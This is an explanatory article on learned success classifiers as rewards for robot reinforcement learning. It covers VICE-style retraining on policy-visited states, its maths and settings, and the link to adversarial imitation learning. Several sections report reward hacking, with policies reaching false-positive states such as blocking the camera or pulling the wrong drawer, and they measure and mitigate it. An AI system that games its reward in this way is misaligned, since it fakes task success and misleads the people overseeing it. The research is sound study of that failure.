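# Retraining a success classifier on the states a policy visits

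## Learned success classifiers and how policies fool them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody can measure success directly, so engineers train a success classifier. This model takes an image or other record of a situation and estimates the probability that the task is done, which becomes the reward. However, the program may reach situations that the classifier labels as successes but a person would not. One widely used remedy is to keep retraining the classifier on the situations the program reaches.

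### From camera images to a reward

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, taught a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, using only a camera to see the table. At each time step, the learning program receives the current image (the *state*) and outputs a small movement of the gripper (the *action*). The rule that picks an action for each state is the *policy*, which here is a neural network. Each step also yields a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the average total reward per attempt. Nobody shows the arm how to push, so it can learn what the designers want only through the reward.

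It is hard to write a reward that is computed from pixels. A person can see at a glance whether a mug is on a coaster, but a program must first find both objects in the image. In earlier robot work, engineers avoided this problem by adding equipment, such as thermal cameras to follow liquids, motion-capture sensors to follow objects, and an accelerometer to track a door. A new task usually required new equipment.

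A success classifier needs only labelled images for training. The user supplies examples of success (photographs of the mug on the coaster) and some of failure (the mug elsewhere). The classifier, a network g, takes an image s and outputs a number g(s) between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the image shows success. Training minimises a loss of −log g(s) for each success image and −log(1 − g(s)) for each failure image, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Once the classifier is trained, the arm can practise for hours without anyone watching, with log g(s) as the reward at each step.

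There is a theoretical reason and a practical one for using the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) treats "the task is done" as an event that has some probability at every step, and sets the reward equal to the log of that probability. Because logs add where probabilities multiply, the total reward of an attempt is the log-probability that the event holds at every step. The paper also derives a version for events that need to happen only once. The practical reason is that the log stretches out small probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives 0.0001 when the mug is far from the coaster, 0.01 when it is halfway there and 0.99 when it has arrived. If the reward is the plain probability, the first half of the move raises it by about 0.01 and the second half by 0.98, so the training algorithm gets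 very little signal from early progress. With the log, each half raises the reward by about 4.6. Singh and colleagues note that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which lets the policy learn from partial progress.

### Why optimisation ends at false positives

A success classifier may well be accurate on photographs held out from its training, but that accuracy is an average over pictures someone chose to take, not over the states the policy visits. Training moves the policy towards whichever states score highest, including those the classifier wrongly scores high.

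If a classifier wrongly accepts one in ten thousand of the images that an untrained arm produces, the arm will reach a few of these false positives by accident during training, because a run of reinforcement learning on a real robot typically collects tens or hundreds of thousands of images. Each false positive earns a high reward, so the algorithm makes the movements that led to it more likely. The arm then returns to those states more often and may eventually reach them on nearly every attempt. Without any change to the classifier, its error rate on the states the policy visits has then risen from 0.01% to almost 100%.

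False negatives, real successes that score low, can slow learning or hide a good solution, but training does not push the policy toward them as it does toward false positives. Singh and colleagues therefore attribute the exploitation of classifiers to false positives. They had a practical test of this idea when they let the robot ask a person to label a few of its images. The standard method, picking the images on which the classifier was least certain, gave poor results. Picking the images with the highest scores worked better, since only a state that scores as a success can be a false positive.

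Many of these errors occur on images unlike any in the classifier's training data. The loss constrains the output on the labelled images and, if training went well, on similar ones. The network still outputs a score for other images, and nothing in its training has pushed that score down. The user who photographed the mug at various spots on the table probably took no picture of the gripper hanging in front of the lens, but the arm can produce that image in a second.

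Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, shows an example from the Berkeley laboratory where this work began. The task was to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier's output as the reward. By the end the output was 1.0, the maximum, but the object was not on the marker. The arm had moved in an unusual way that none of the negative examples resembled. Judged by reward alone, the run would have looked like a complete success. Singh argues that to prevent this in advance, the user would have to supply negatives covering every part of the space the robot might visit, which is infeasible for camera images.

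### The same failure in reward models of 2026

The Berkeley classifiers were small networks, each trained for one task. Current reward models start from large vision-language models and learn from recordings of many robots. They may have fewer blind spots as a result, but policies still find them.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, March 2026) presents a reward model trained on more than a million recorded attempts, including failures, from 21 kinds of robot. The paper compares it with RoboReward, an earlier model that grades attempts from 1 to 5. A real arm had to move a bowl from a cluttered dish rack to the table, and the reward model supplied the reward and determined when the task was done. During training, RoboReward detected success correctly 6 times and falsely 45 times, often giving 5 out of 5 when the arm had picked up the wrong object. Robometer detected success correctly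 18 times, with no false detections. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward.

The 55% was a large improvement, even though almost nine in ten of the successes RoboReward declared were false. The policy did not improve on a two-stage task in which the arm had to put corn into a pot and then put on the lid. The arm tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often classified this as a success, so the arm moved on to the lid. After training, the success rate was still 20%, and the policy often dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack. Robometer's policy reached 70% on the same task.

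However, zero false positives on one task doesn't mean a classifier is reliable in general, and policies can exploit even Robometer. In *CRITICHACK*, released in October, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation, using Robometer's success probability at the end of each attempt as the reward. They kept Robometer frozen throughout and used the simulator's record of the objects to check what the policies did. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open, and an attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot pulled that drawer more than 20 mm further without opening the middle one far enough. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's true measure of task completion, with the same starting policy, algorithm and budget of 5,040 attempts per run. They then tested all the policies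 on the same 512 starting conditions.

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and committed wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The changes after training, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were these:

| Reward during training | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) |
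| True task completion | 5 | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) |

All five Robometer runs raised both the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures. Training on the true reward raised success at least as much but left wrong-object failures about the same, so the learned reward caused the increase, not the task or the algorithm. The result also held on a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures there rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion.

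The usual checks do not reveal this failure, which makes it harder to notice than the Berkeley one. Success went up, and Robometer had looked like a good classifier on the starting policy's attempts, where it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. For wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was higher because at least three quarters of the failures were attempts in which little happened, and these are easy to score low.

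Luo and colleagues explain which outcomes become more frequent. If training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of weight β, for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the best policy produces each attempt τ with probability proportional to π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β), where r(τ) is its reward. When the penalty is strong, so that the policy moves only a little, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Successes and wrong-object failures therefore both became more frequent, at the expense of attempts in which little happened. The false positives could increase without outscoring the real successes, because they outscored most of what the policy was doing before.

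Luo and colleagues also used this account to predict, before training, which of three arrangements Robometer would get wrong in a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Full-scale training covered only two simulated tasks, and the physical trials covered only the drawer, so it is unknown how common the effect is across robot tasks. I find no reason in the account for it to be rare, because a policy that mostly fails will have a low average, which a plausible-looking mistake easily beats.

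A reward can also fail by being too strict. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, using only the scores of a video-reading model as reward. They tested several such models and compared each one's perceived success with the robot's true success. They call high perceived but low true success *reward hacking*. When both are low, they call the failure *signal-limited*: the model correctly scores the task as unfinished, but its scores are so flat or noisy that the policy learns nothing from them. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, general-purpose models that newer ones have since overtaken, failed mostly by reward hacking. The failures of their own model, SOLE-R1, were mostly signal-limited, for instance because it missed the brief moment when a latch gave way. SOLE-R1 still did best overall, with at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for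 GPT-5. A designer who makes a classifier harder to fool should therefore check that it still rewards partial progress.

Reward hacking rose substantially when a version of SOLE-R1 was trained only on expert recordings, even though its training data still included artificial failures made by playing stretches of video backwards. The full version was also trained on examples of robots going astray after random movements. Reversed expert videos apparently do not resemble a learning robot's behavior closely enough to serve as the only negatives.

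### Letting the policy supply the failures

No user can list in advance the states that will fool a classifier, but the policy reaches them as it trains against it. VICE, a method by Fu and colleagues, labels the states the policy visits as failures, retrains the classifier with these policy negatives added, and then continues training the policy. In the Berkeley example, VICE would add images of the arm's peculiar movement, which the user's negatives didn't include.

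Policy negatives take little human work to label because people check few, if any, of them. Singh and colleagues had a person check between 25 and 75 images per run, but a run collects tens of thousands of images or more. The other policy negatives count as failures simply because the policy produced them. Early in training, that is nearly always correct. Later, if training goes well, the arm starts to push the mug onto the coaster, and images of these successes enter the training set as failures too.

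## The retraining loop, step by step

In VICE, the user supplies only examples of success, and the policy supplies all the failures. The policy and the classifier both start untrained and improve in turn. The algorithm that Fu and colleagues published comes down to five steps:

1. The user collects success examples: states in which the task is done, each with the action taken there. This set stays fixed for the rest of training.
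2. The current policy controls the agent for a number of attempts. This produces a batch of visited states and actions, which nobody labels.
3. The classifier trains on the success examples, with label 1, and on the batch from step 2, with label 0. The loss is the same logarithmic one that a frozen classifier uses. The result is a new classifier.
4. The new classifier scores the batch, and the scores become rewards. The reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the policy's weights. The result is a new policy.
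5. The algorithm discards the batch and returns to step 2 with the new policy.

Suppose that after some rounds the arm starts holding its gripper in front of the lens, and the classifier scores the resulting images at 0.9. If 2,000 of the 10,000 images in the next batch look like this, the classifier receives all 2,000 as failures in step 3. No success example resembles them, so their score falls, and the policy gets a low reward for producing them in step 4. With a frozen classifier, the reward would have stayed at log 0.9, which is almost the maximum. In each round, the classifier receives the batch as negatives and trains on it before the policy does.

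Any real successes in the batch also get the label 0, but they resemble the success examples, which are labeled 1. The classifier therefore trains on both labels for similar images and gives them a score between 0 and 1.

The success examples include actions because VICE builds the policy into its classifier. The network estimates p, the probability of the event, and the classifier outputs p/(p + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s. This formula can't be evaluated without an action. That requirement is a problem when the examples are photographs, which don't record actions, and the version for real robots removes it.

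### Once or at every step

The user of VICE also chooses whether the event should happen at every time step (an ALL request), at least once during the attempt (an ANY request), or at one particular step, such as the last (an AT request). This choice determines how the algorithm combines the classifier's probabilities into a value for each action.

Let pₜ be the probability that the event happens at step t, given the state sₜ and the action aₜ. The value Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the logarithm of the probability that the agent meets the request from step t onward if it takes action aₜ. V(sₜ₊₁) is the corresponding value of the next state, taken over all the actions available there, and E is the average over the states that might come next. A *backup equation* computes the value of one step from the value of the next, so the calculation runs backwards from the end of the attempt. For ALL, the equation is

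Q(sₜ, aₜ) = log pₜ + log E[exp V(sₜ₊₁)]

The first term covers the current step and the second all the later ones. For ANY, the equation is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = log( pₜ + (1 − pₜ) · E[exp V(sₜ₊₁)] )

Here the event either happens now, or does not happen now and must happen later. If the next state is partly random, both equations are too optimistic because they let the agent count on lucky outcomes. Fu and colleagues therefore derive training versions of the equations that follow each recorded attempt and replace the average with the value of the next recorded step.

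The two requests can rank the same attempts differently. Suppose a robot arm throws a block at a target, and each attempt lasts three steps. One throw sends the block through the target and out the other side, with event probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Another leaves the block nearby, with a probability of 0.4 at each step. Under ALL, the first throw scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the second scores 0.4³ = 0.064, so the second is better. Under ANY, the first scores 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.919 and the second scores 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, so the first is better.

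Fu and colleagues saw this difference when they trained a simulated arm to throw a block, using hand-written event probabilities. The ANY policy tended to throw the block through the goal, while the ALL policy tossed it a short way and left it near the goal. The average distance to the goal was nearly the same (0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL), but the minimum distance was smaller for ANY (0.25, against 0.36 for ALL).

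ANY suits tasks that are done once. Fu and colleagues recommend it for reaching a place or completing a job, since the user rarely cares at which step this happens. ALL suits tasks such as keeping a robot balanced, and it penalises every step before the goal, even though the agent can't avoid those steps. But many tasks that are done once have a result that should last. Under ANY, a mug that slides across the coaster and off again counts as a success, whatever the arm does afterwards. ANY is therefore a good choice for pushing a mug only if the attempt stops at the first success. Otherwise ALL is safer, because it rewards arriving early and staying.

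Errors in a learned classifier are another reason to be cautious with ANY. A single image with a false score of 0.99 almost completely satisfies the request, whereas under ALL the policy would have to stay in such states. Low scores can also add up. If the classifier gives 0.1 to an image of an idle arm, and the arm stays idle for 50 steps, the ANY equation puts the probability of success at 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, because it treats the same repeated error as 50 independent chances of success.

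With learned classifiers, the agent ended up about equally far from the goal under ALL and ANY on each of the three tasks that Fu and colleagues tried. ALL is more convenient because it is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with log pₜ as the reward, plus a bonus for varied actions. Existing algorithms can run it unchanged, while ANY needs its own backup equation. The robot version of VICE uses ALL.

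### What had to change for a real robot

The original loop is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from attempts made by the current policy and then discards them. This is practical in simulation, where Fu and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 10 million in all, on two of the three tasks. Singh and colleagues' robot took about 90 minutes to complete 6,200 steps while learning to push a mug. At that speed, 10 million steps would take about 100 days of continuous movement.

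Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the policy's training algorithm with soft actor-critic, which is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from steps that earlier policies took. It stores every step in a *replay buffer* and trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the future reward from an action in a given state. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates. Each step on the robot can contribute to many updates, and the whole run on the mug task fitted into those 90 minutes.

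This change affects where the negatives come from. In the original loop, they are states the latest policy visited. The replay buffer holds states from every policy so far, and in a long run most of them come from policies that have since been replaced. The standard correction is *importance weighting*, which weights each stored step by how likely the current policy is to produce it. Singh and colleagues left the weights out and drew negatives directly from the buffer, so the classifier compares the success examples with a mixture of states from all the policies so far, not just the current one. They relied on earlier work on adversarial imitation learning, which had dropped the weights in theory and in practice.

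The classifier's formula requires a state and an action, but a user's photograph of a mug on a coaster shows only the state. The algorithm samples an action from the current policy each time it uses a success example in training, so the user doesn't have to invent one. Singh and colleagues argue that once the policy behaves like the expert, its actions are the expert's actions, so the loop has the same end point as it would with true actions. This argument does not cover the early rounds, when the policy is untrained, but the sampled actions probably matter little then because the photographs look so different from the robot's images.

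The third change is to store only the state, the action and the next state in the buffer, without the reward that ordinary soft actor-critic stores with each step. The algorithm computes the reward with the latest classifier whenever it draws a step for training. With stored rewards, false positives would keep their old rewards after the classifier had learned to reject them. Suppose the classifier once scored the gripper in front of the lens at 0.9, a reward of −0.1, and now scores it at 0.001, a reward of −6.9. If half of those images in the buffer still carried the old reward, the critic would learn an average of about −3.5. A mug halfway to the coaster, with a score of 0.01, gets −4.6, so training would still favor blocking the lens over pushing the mug.

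The person who checks a few images per run also has less to do in this version. Every 250 or 500 steps, depending on the task, the robot shows the person the highest-scoring image since the last check. If the person confirms that it shows a success, the algorithm adds it to the success examples. If not, the algorithm does nothing, because the image is already in the buffer as a negative. However, the published procedure has no step that removes a confirmed success from the buffer, so the classifier can keep receiving the same image with both labels.

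### Choices the algorithm leaves open

The published procedures fix the order of the steps but leave a number of settings to the person who runs them. The two versions differ on most of these:

| | Fu and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success examples per task | 500 to 10,000 | 80 on the real robot, 10 in simulation, plus any added by queries |
| Source of negatives | Latest batch | Whole replay buffer |
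| Robot steps between rounds of classifier training | 5,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewards for old steps | Not needed | Recomputed at every use |

More success examples are always better for the classifier, but collecting them takes the user's time. With a small, fixed set, the network can overfit, memorising the particular photographs and giving a low score to a real success that looks slightly different. Fu and colleagues used 500 examples for a simulated four-legged robot, whose state was a short list of joint angles and coordinates, but 10,000 for an arm that pushed a cylinder and received camera images. Eighty photographs were enough for Singh and colleagues partly because the person's answers during training added new successes from the robot's own attempts.

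The variety of the success examples probably matters as much as their number. In one task, the robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, and the success examples showed placements in different slots. The trained policy usually chose the nearest slot. If the examples had shown only the left slot, every book the robot put into the right one would have entered training as a failure, with no success example to counter it. The retrained classifier would have learned to reject a correct solution. A frozen classifier trained without such negatives might have accepted it, so gaps in the success examples do more harm when the policy supplies the failures.

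The ratio of positives to negatives in a batch can also be chosen freely, because the algorithm draws them from separate sets. With 80 photographs and 25,000 stored images, a batch of 256 drawn in proportion would contain less than one photograph on average. The simplest remedy is to draw half the batch from each set, as Fu and colleagues did for their frozen comparison classifier. With k negatives for each positive, the log-odds of a well-trained classifier fall by log k for every state. A constant change in the reward does not affect which policy is best if every attempt has the same length, but it does if attempts end at success. A lower reward per step then favors finishing quickly, while a positive reward per step favors delay. Anyone who lets attempts end early should therefore check the sign of the reward before changing the balance.

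The negatives can include every state in an attempt or only the last one. VICE uses every state, which gives the classifier more data and catches false positives wherever they occur in the attempt. It also mislabels more successes. If the mug reaches the coaster at step 20 of 50 and stays there, about 30 images of a finished task become negatives, compared with one if only final states are used. But with final states only, the classifier receives just one negative per attempt and misses any earlier false positives. That is acceptable only if the policy is rewarded for the final state alone.

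The appendix to the VICE paper supports matching the negatives to the request. For ALL, the negatives should be states from the whole attempt; for AT, states from the chosen step; and for ANY, the state in which the event first happens. Since nobody observes the event, the algorithm would have to pick that last state using the classifier's own probabilities, and the classifier's errors would then affect which negatives it received. The published procedure avoids this by training on all the collected states, whichever request the user makes.

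Another option is to separate failed attempts from successful ones. *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (2024) trains a reward model with two losses. One trains the model on how reward should rise during a successful attempt, and the other trains it to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. This avoids labelling every visited state a failure, but it requires a way to identify failed attempts. A reliable test for failure would be a better source of labels than VICE's assumption, but VICE is meant for cases where no such test exists.

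Recent negatives reflect the policy's current behaviour, while old ones keep the classifier from forgetting mistakes the policy no longer makes. The off-policy version samples uniformly from the whole buffer, so new behaviour makes up a shrinking share of the negatives. After 20,000 steps, the latest 1,000 account for 5% of the draws. Suppose the classifier trains on ten batches of 128 negatives before the next 1,000 steps. About 64 of the 1,280 negatives will be recent, and if a new false positive fills a tenth of the recent steps, about six of those will be examples of it. That may be too few to correct the score promptly. Using only the latest steps avoids this but lets the classifier forget earlier mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to draw a fixed share of each batch's negatives, perhaps half, from recent steps and the rest from the whole buffer.

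How often to retrain depends on how quickly the policy can exploit an error. If the classifier stays unchanged for too long, the policy has time to settle on a false positive. If it changes too quickly, the critic's estimates are based on an outdated reward, and the classifier may learn to separate success examples from visited states so well that its score stops being useful. Singh and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100 classifier updates after every 1,000 steps of simulated practice. Ten worked well in nearly every case, and five was slightly better for one method on a door-opening task. These numbers are a sensible starting point, but they come from three simulated tasks with small networks and images of 48 by 48 pixels.

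Recomputing old rewards is the easiest of these decisions. It takes one extra pass through the classifier for each batch, and in the Berkeley system the classifier was no larger than the policy network. There is little reason to skip it when the classifier changes and the buffer holds old steps. However, the critic's estimates will reflect the old rewards until it has trained further on the new ones. The policy may therefore briefly continue to pursue a false positive that the corrected classifier no longer labels a success.

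### VICE in the SERL software

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a free software package for reinforcement learning on real robots. Users can specify the reward with a hand-written rule, which works when the gripper's position is enough to show success, with a frozen classifier, or with VICE, which updates the classifier after each iteration. SERL's policy training builds on a variant of soft actor-critic, so it too can reuse old steps.

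The package's own experiments did not use VICE. For inserting a component into a circuit board, the reward came from the known target position. For routing a cable and for moving an object between bins, it came from a binary classifier. The worked examples don't use VICE either. In SERL's guide to real robots, two of the four examples check whether the gripper has reached a target pose, and the other two use classifiers trained before the policy starts to learn. The three simulated examples in SERL's quick-start guide cover training from states, from images, and from images with demonstrations, and none of them retrains a classifier. The guides therefore don't show how many examples to use with VICE, how to balance the batches or how often to retrain the classifier, and the values from Singh and colleagues are the closest substitute.

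The cable example also turns the classifier's output into a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, instead of using the log-probability given in the paper. This discards the signal for partial progress. SERL can work without that signal because each task starts with 20 demonstrations recorded by a person steering the robot. Half of every training batch comes from these demonstrations, so the policy learns from successful attempts from the beginning and doesn't have to find its first reward by chance.

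Demonstrations end in success, so a VICE program that took its negatives from all the stored data would label some of the clearest successes as failures. Human corrections, in which a person steps in during training and guides the robot, cause the same problem because the states they reach are more likely to be successes than those the policy reaches alone. SERL's front page has recommended such corrections since June 2024, in addition to demonstrations at the start. The safest approach is to record who controlled the robot at each step and draw negatives only from steps the policy chose.

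Later tools take different approaches. Hugging Face's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide* describes a successor to SERL that first trains the reward classifier on a small set of demonstrations. People then intervene while the policy learns, to guide exploration and correct unsafe behaviour. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead continues to adjust the reward model adversarially during reinforcement learning. This model learns from videos to estimate how far a task has progressed, so retraining on the policy's own experience is not limited to yes-or-no classifiers.

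## What the retrained classifier measures, and the link to generative adversarial networks

The policy's real successes are labeled as failures in training, so the retrained classifier gives a finished task a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on how often the state occurs among the success examples and among the policy negatives, so it is not a probability of success, and it changes as the policy improves.

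### A score that depends on the policy

Let pE(s) be the probability of state s among the success examples, and pπ(s) the *visitation distribution*, the share of its time that the policy spends in s. D(s) is the classifier's score. If every batch contains as many success examples as policy negatives, the loss from state s is proportional to

−pE(s) log D(s) − pπ(s) log(1 − D(s))

This is lowest where its slope with respect to D(s), −pE(s)/D(s) + pπ(s)/(1 − D(s)), equals zero. Solving for D(s) gives the best possible classifier:

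D(s) = pE(s) / (pE(s) + pπ(s))

The odds, D(s)/(1 − D(s)), are then pE(s)/pπ(s). This is the *density ratio*, which is how probable the state is among the success examples divided by how probable it is among the negatives. Whether the task is done affects this ratio only through the user's choice of examples.

A false positive that is absent from the success examples has pE(s) = 0, so its best score is 0, even if the policy rarely visits it. This is why blocking the lens with the gripper no longer earns a high score after retraining. But if a state is in neither the success examples nor the visited states, both terms of the loss are zero there and any score is equally good, so new false positives remain possible.

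The derivation assumes the classifier can set the score of each state separately. Given 80 photographs of a mug on a coaster as successes, such a classifier would accept those exact images and reject every new photograph of a mug on a coaster. A real network gives similar images similar scores, so it can recognise new successes, but it can also accept failures that look like successes.

Suppose the success examples put probability 0.98 on the goal state G, where the mug is on the coaster, and 0.02 elsewhere, perhaps because the mug had slid off in one photograph out of fifty. If the policy spends half its time at G, the classifier's score there is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.5) = 0.662. After more training, the policy spends 0.98 of its time at G, and the score falls to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.98) = 0.5. The score falls only because the policy visits G more often, since the mug is on the coaster in both cases.

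If the policy becomes even more reliable and spends 0.998 of its time at G, the score there drops to 0.495, while the score elsewhere is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.002) = 0.909. The reward is then higher for moving the mug off the coaster again. The loop pulls the policy towards the proportions in the examples, including the user's mistakes, even if the policy could do better.

A frozen classifier doesn't have this problem. If all its negatives are real failures, G never appears among them, and the best score at G stays at 1 whatever the policy does. A retrained classifier is a poor success detector, so counting successes requires a separate check. With a threshold of 0.6, it would accept G as a success under the policy that spends half its time there but reject it under the better policy.

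The score falls more slowly when the negatives come from a replay buffer, as in the robot version of VICE, because pπ is then an average over all the policies so far. Suppose half the buffer dates from before the arm reached the coaster and half comes from a policy that spends 0.98 of its time there. G then makes up 0.49 of the negatives, and its score is 0.667. The reward at the goal stays higher for longer, but it still falls as newer steps fill the buffer.

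### Three ways to turn the score into a reward

Adversarial methods mostly use one of three rewards: log D, log D − log(1 − D) or −log(1 − D). The middle one is the logarithm of the density ratio. The table gives all three for the goal example, with everything outside G treated as a single state:

| Reward | At G, policy there 50% of the time | Elsewhere, same policy | At G, policy there 98% of the time | Elsewhere, same policy |
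|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −0.412 | −3.258 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.673 | −3.219 | 0 | 0 |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.085 | 0.039 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

While the policy visits G too rarely, all three rewards are higher there than elsewhere, so they push it towards the goal. Once its visits match the examples, each reward is the same everywhere, so the rewards no longer push the policy in any direction.

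If an attempt can end early, the sign of the reward also matters. log D is never positive, so it favours ending the attempt quickly, even by knocking the mug off the table. Delay is favoured under −log(1 − D), which is never negative. If the designer of the half-trained policy now ends each attempt when the mug arrives, then at the scores in the table, one step at G gives a reward of 1.085, while 50 steps of hovering elsewhere give 50 × 0.039, about 1.96. The policy therefore does better by never finishing. With log D − log(1 − D), the reward for a step can be positive or negative, depending on whether the state is more common in the examples or in the policy's visits.

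The formulas also differ in how they reward partial progress. If the mug's score D has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01 by the time it is halfway to the coaster, log D and log D − log(1 − D) both rise by about 4.6. But −log(1 − D) rises by only 0.01, so a policy trained on it gets almost no signal until the mug is nearly at the coaster.

However, log D has an advantage when the classifier is overconfident about a false positive, because no state can receive a much higher reward than a confidently recognised success. Suppose a real success scores 0.99 and a false positive 0.9999. Then log D is close to zero for both, and the false positive's reward is only about 0.01 higher. The other two formulas give the real success about 4.6 and the false positive about 9.2, so the policy would give up real successes to reach the false positive.

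### The policy as the generator

The formula for the best classifier comes from work on generating images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. They trained the *discriminator* to estimate the probability that an image is real rather than generated, and the *generator* to turn random numbers into images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. This pair is called a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN.

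The retraining loop has the same parts as a generative adversarial network. The success examples correspond to the real images, the states the policy visits correspond to the generated images, and the retrained classifier is the discriminator. The policy is the generator, although it needs the robot and the table to produce states.

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that, when the discriminator is optimal, the generator minimises the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, apart from constants. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. In the goal example, it falls from 0.177 to 0 as the policy's share of time at G rises from 0.5 to 0.98. When the generator is perfect, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. The proof assumes that the discriminator is optimal in every round, and in practice the two networks can oscillate instead of settling.

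Two of the three rewards come from that paper. The generator's original objective was equivalent to maximising −log(1 − D). Early in training, when the discriminator scores everything the generator makes near zero, this objective gives a very weak signal, for the same reason it gives the half-moved mug almost no reward. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended maximising log D, which has the same end point but gives a stronger signal at the start.

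*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied this scheme to policies. Its method, GAIL, learns from recordings of an expert doing the whole task. An older approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, first looks for a reward under which the expert does better than any other policy, then trains a policy on that reward. The search is slow because each candidate reward requires its own run of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon asked which policy this process produces, so that they could train it directly.

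Their answer uses the *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a), which measures how often a policy is in state s and takes action a, with later steps counting for less. If the reward can be any function, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning gives a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The proof treats matching the expert as an optimisation problem with one constraint for each state and action, which requires the policy to take that action in that state as often as the expert does. The learned rewards are the multipliers on these constraints. A reward rises where the policy goes less often than the expert and falls where it goes more often, until the two occupancy measures match. The score at G is one of these multipliers, so it can fall even though G is just as good a state as before.

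Exact matching is a bad goal when there are only a few recordings, because the policy could never enter a state that the expert happened not to visit. GAIL therefore minimises a smoother measure of the difference. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the objective as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a bonus for varied actions. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that rewards learned this way may not correspond to any true reward, though they still work for matching the expert. It also writes GAIL with the labels reversed, so that D is high for the policy's steps. Anyone copying a reward formula should therefore check which convention it uses.

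*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) still lists GAIL's descendants as one of two main families of methods that learn from an expert's states and actions.

### Separating the reward from the policy

A reward that changes with every round is awkward to reuse. Someone training a second robot on the same task would prefer a reward that describes the task rather than the first robot's progress. Finn and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found that a GAN can learn such a reward if its discriminator has a particular form.

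They started from a standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, that the expert produces an attempt τ with probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is the attempt's total reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the resulting discriminator, in which q(τ) is the probability that the current policy produces the attempt:

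D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ))

An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole density ratio, but here q supplies the policy's part, so the network has to learn only R and Z. This form also explains the third reward. For this discriminator, log D − log(1 − D) equals R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). Averaged over the policy's attempts, this is the expected reward plus the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its attempts are, minus a constant. A policy trained on the log of the density ratio therefore maximises R plus a bonus for variety, the same objective as in that kind of inverse reinforcement learning.

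Scoring whole attempts is noisy, so Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, scored single steps. Their method, AIRL, uses the discriminator

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

where f is the network that the algorithm trains and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of the action, as before. Suppose each attempt is a single choice, always from the same start, between putting the mug on the coaster and leaving it. The expert puts it there 98% of the time. When the policy does so half the time, the best D for that choice is 0.662, and when the policy matches the expert, it is 0.5, as in the goal example. But f = log 0.98 = −0.020 gives the right score in both cases, so f can stay the same while D falls.

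With more than one step, f is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues note that a fully trained f gives the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy usually achieves from that state. The advantage includes the action's later consequences, which depend on how the robot and its surroundings behave. AIRL therefore splits f into g + γh(s′) − h(s), where s and s′ are the current and next states, γ is the discount on future reward, and h accounts for those consequences. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), g recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state and g takes only the state as input.

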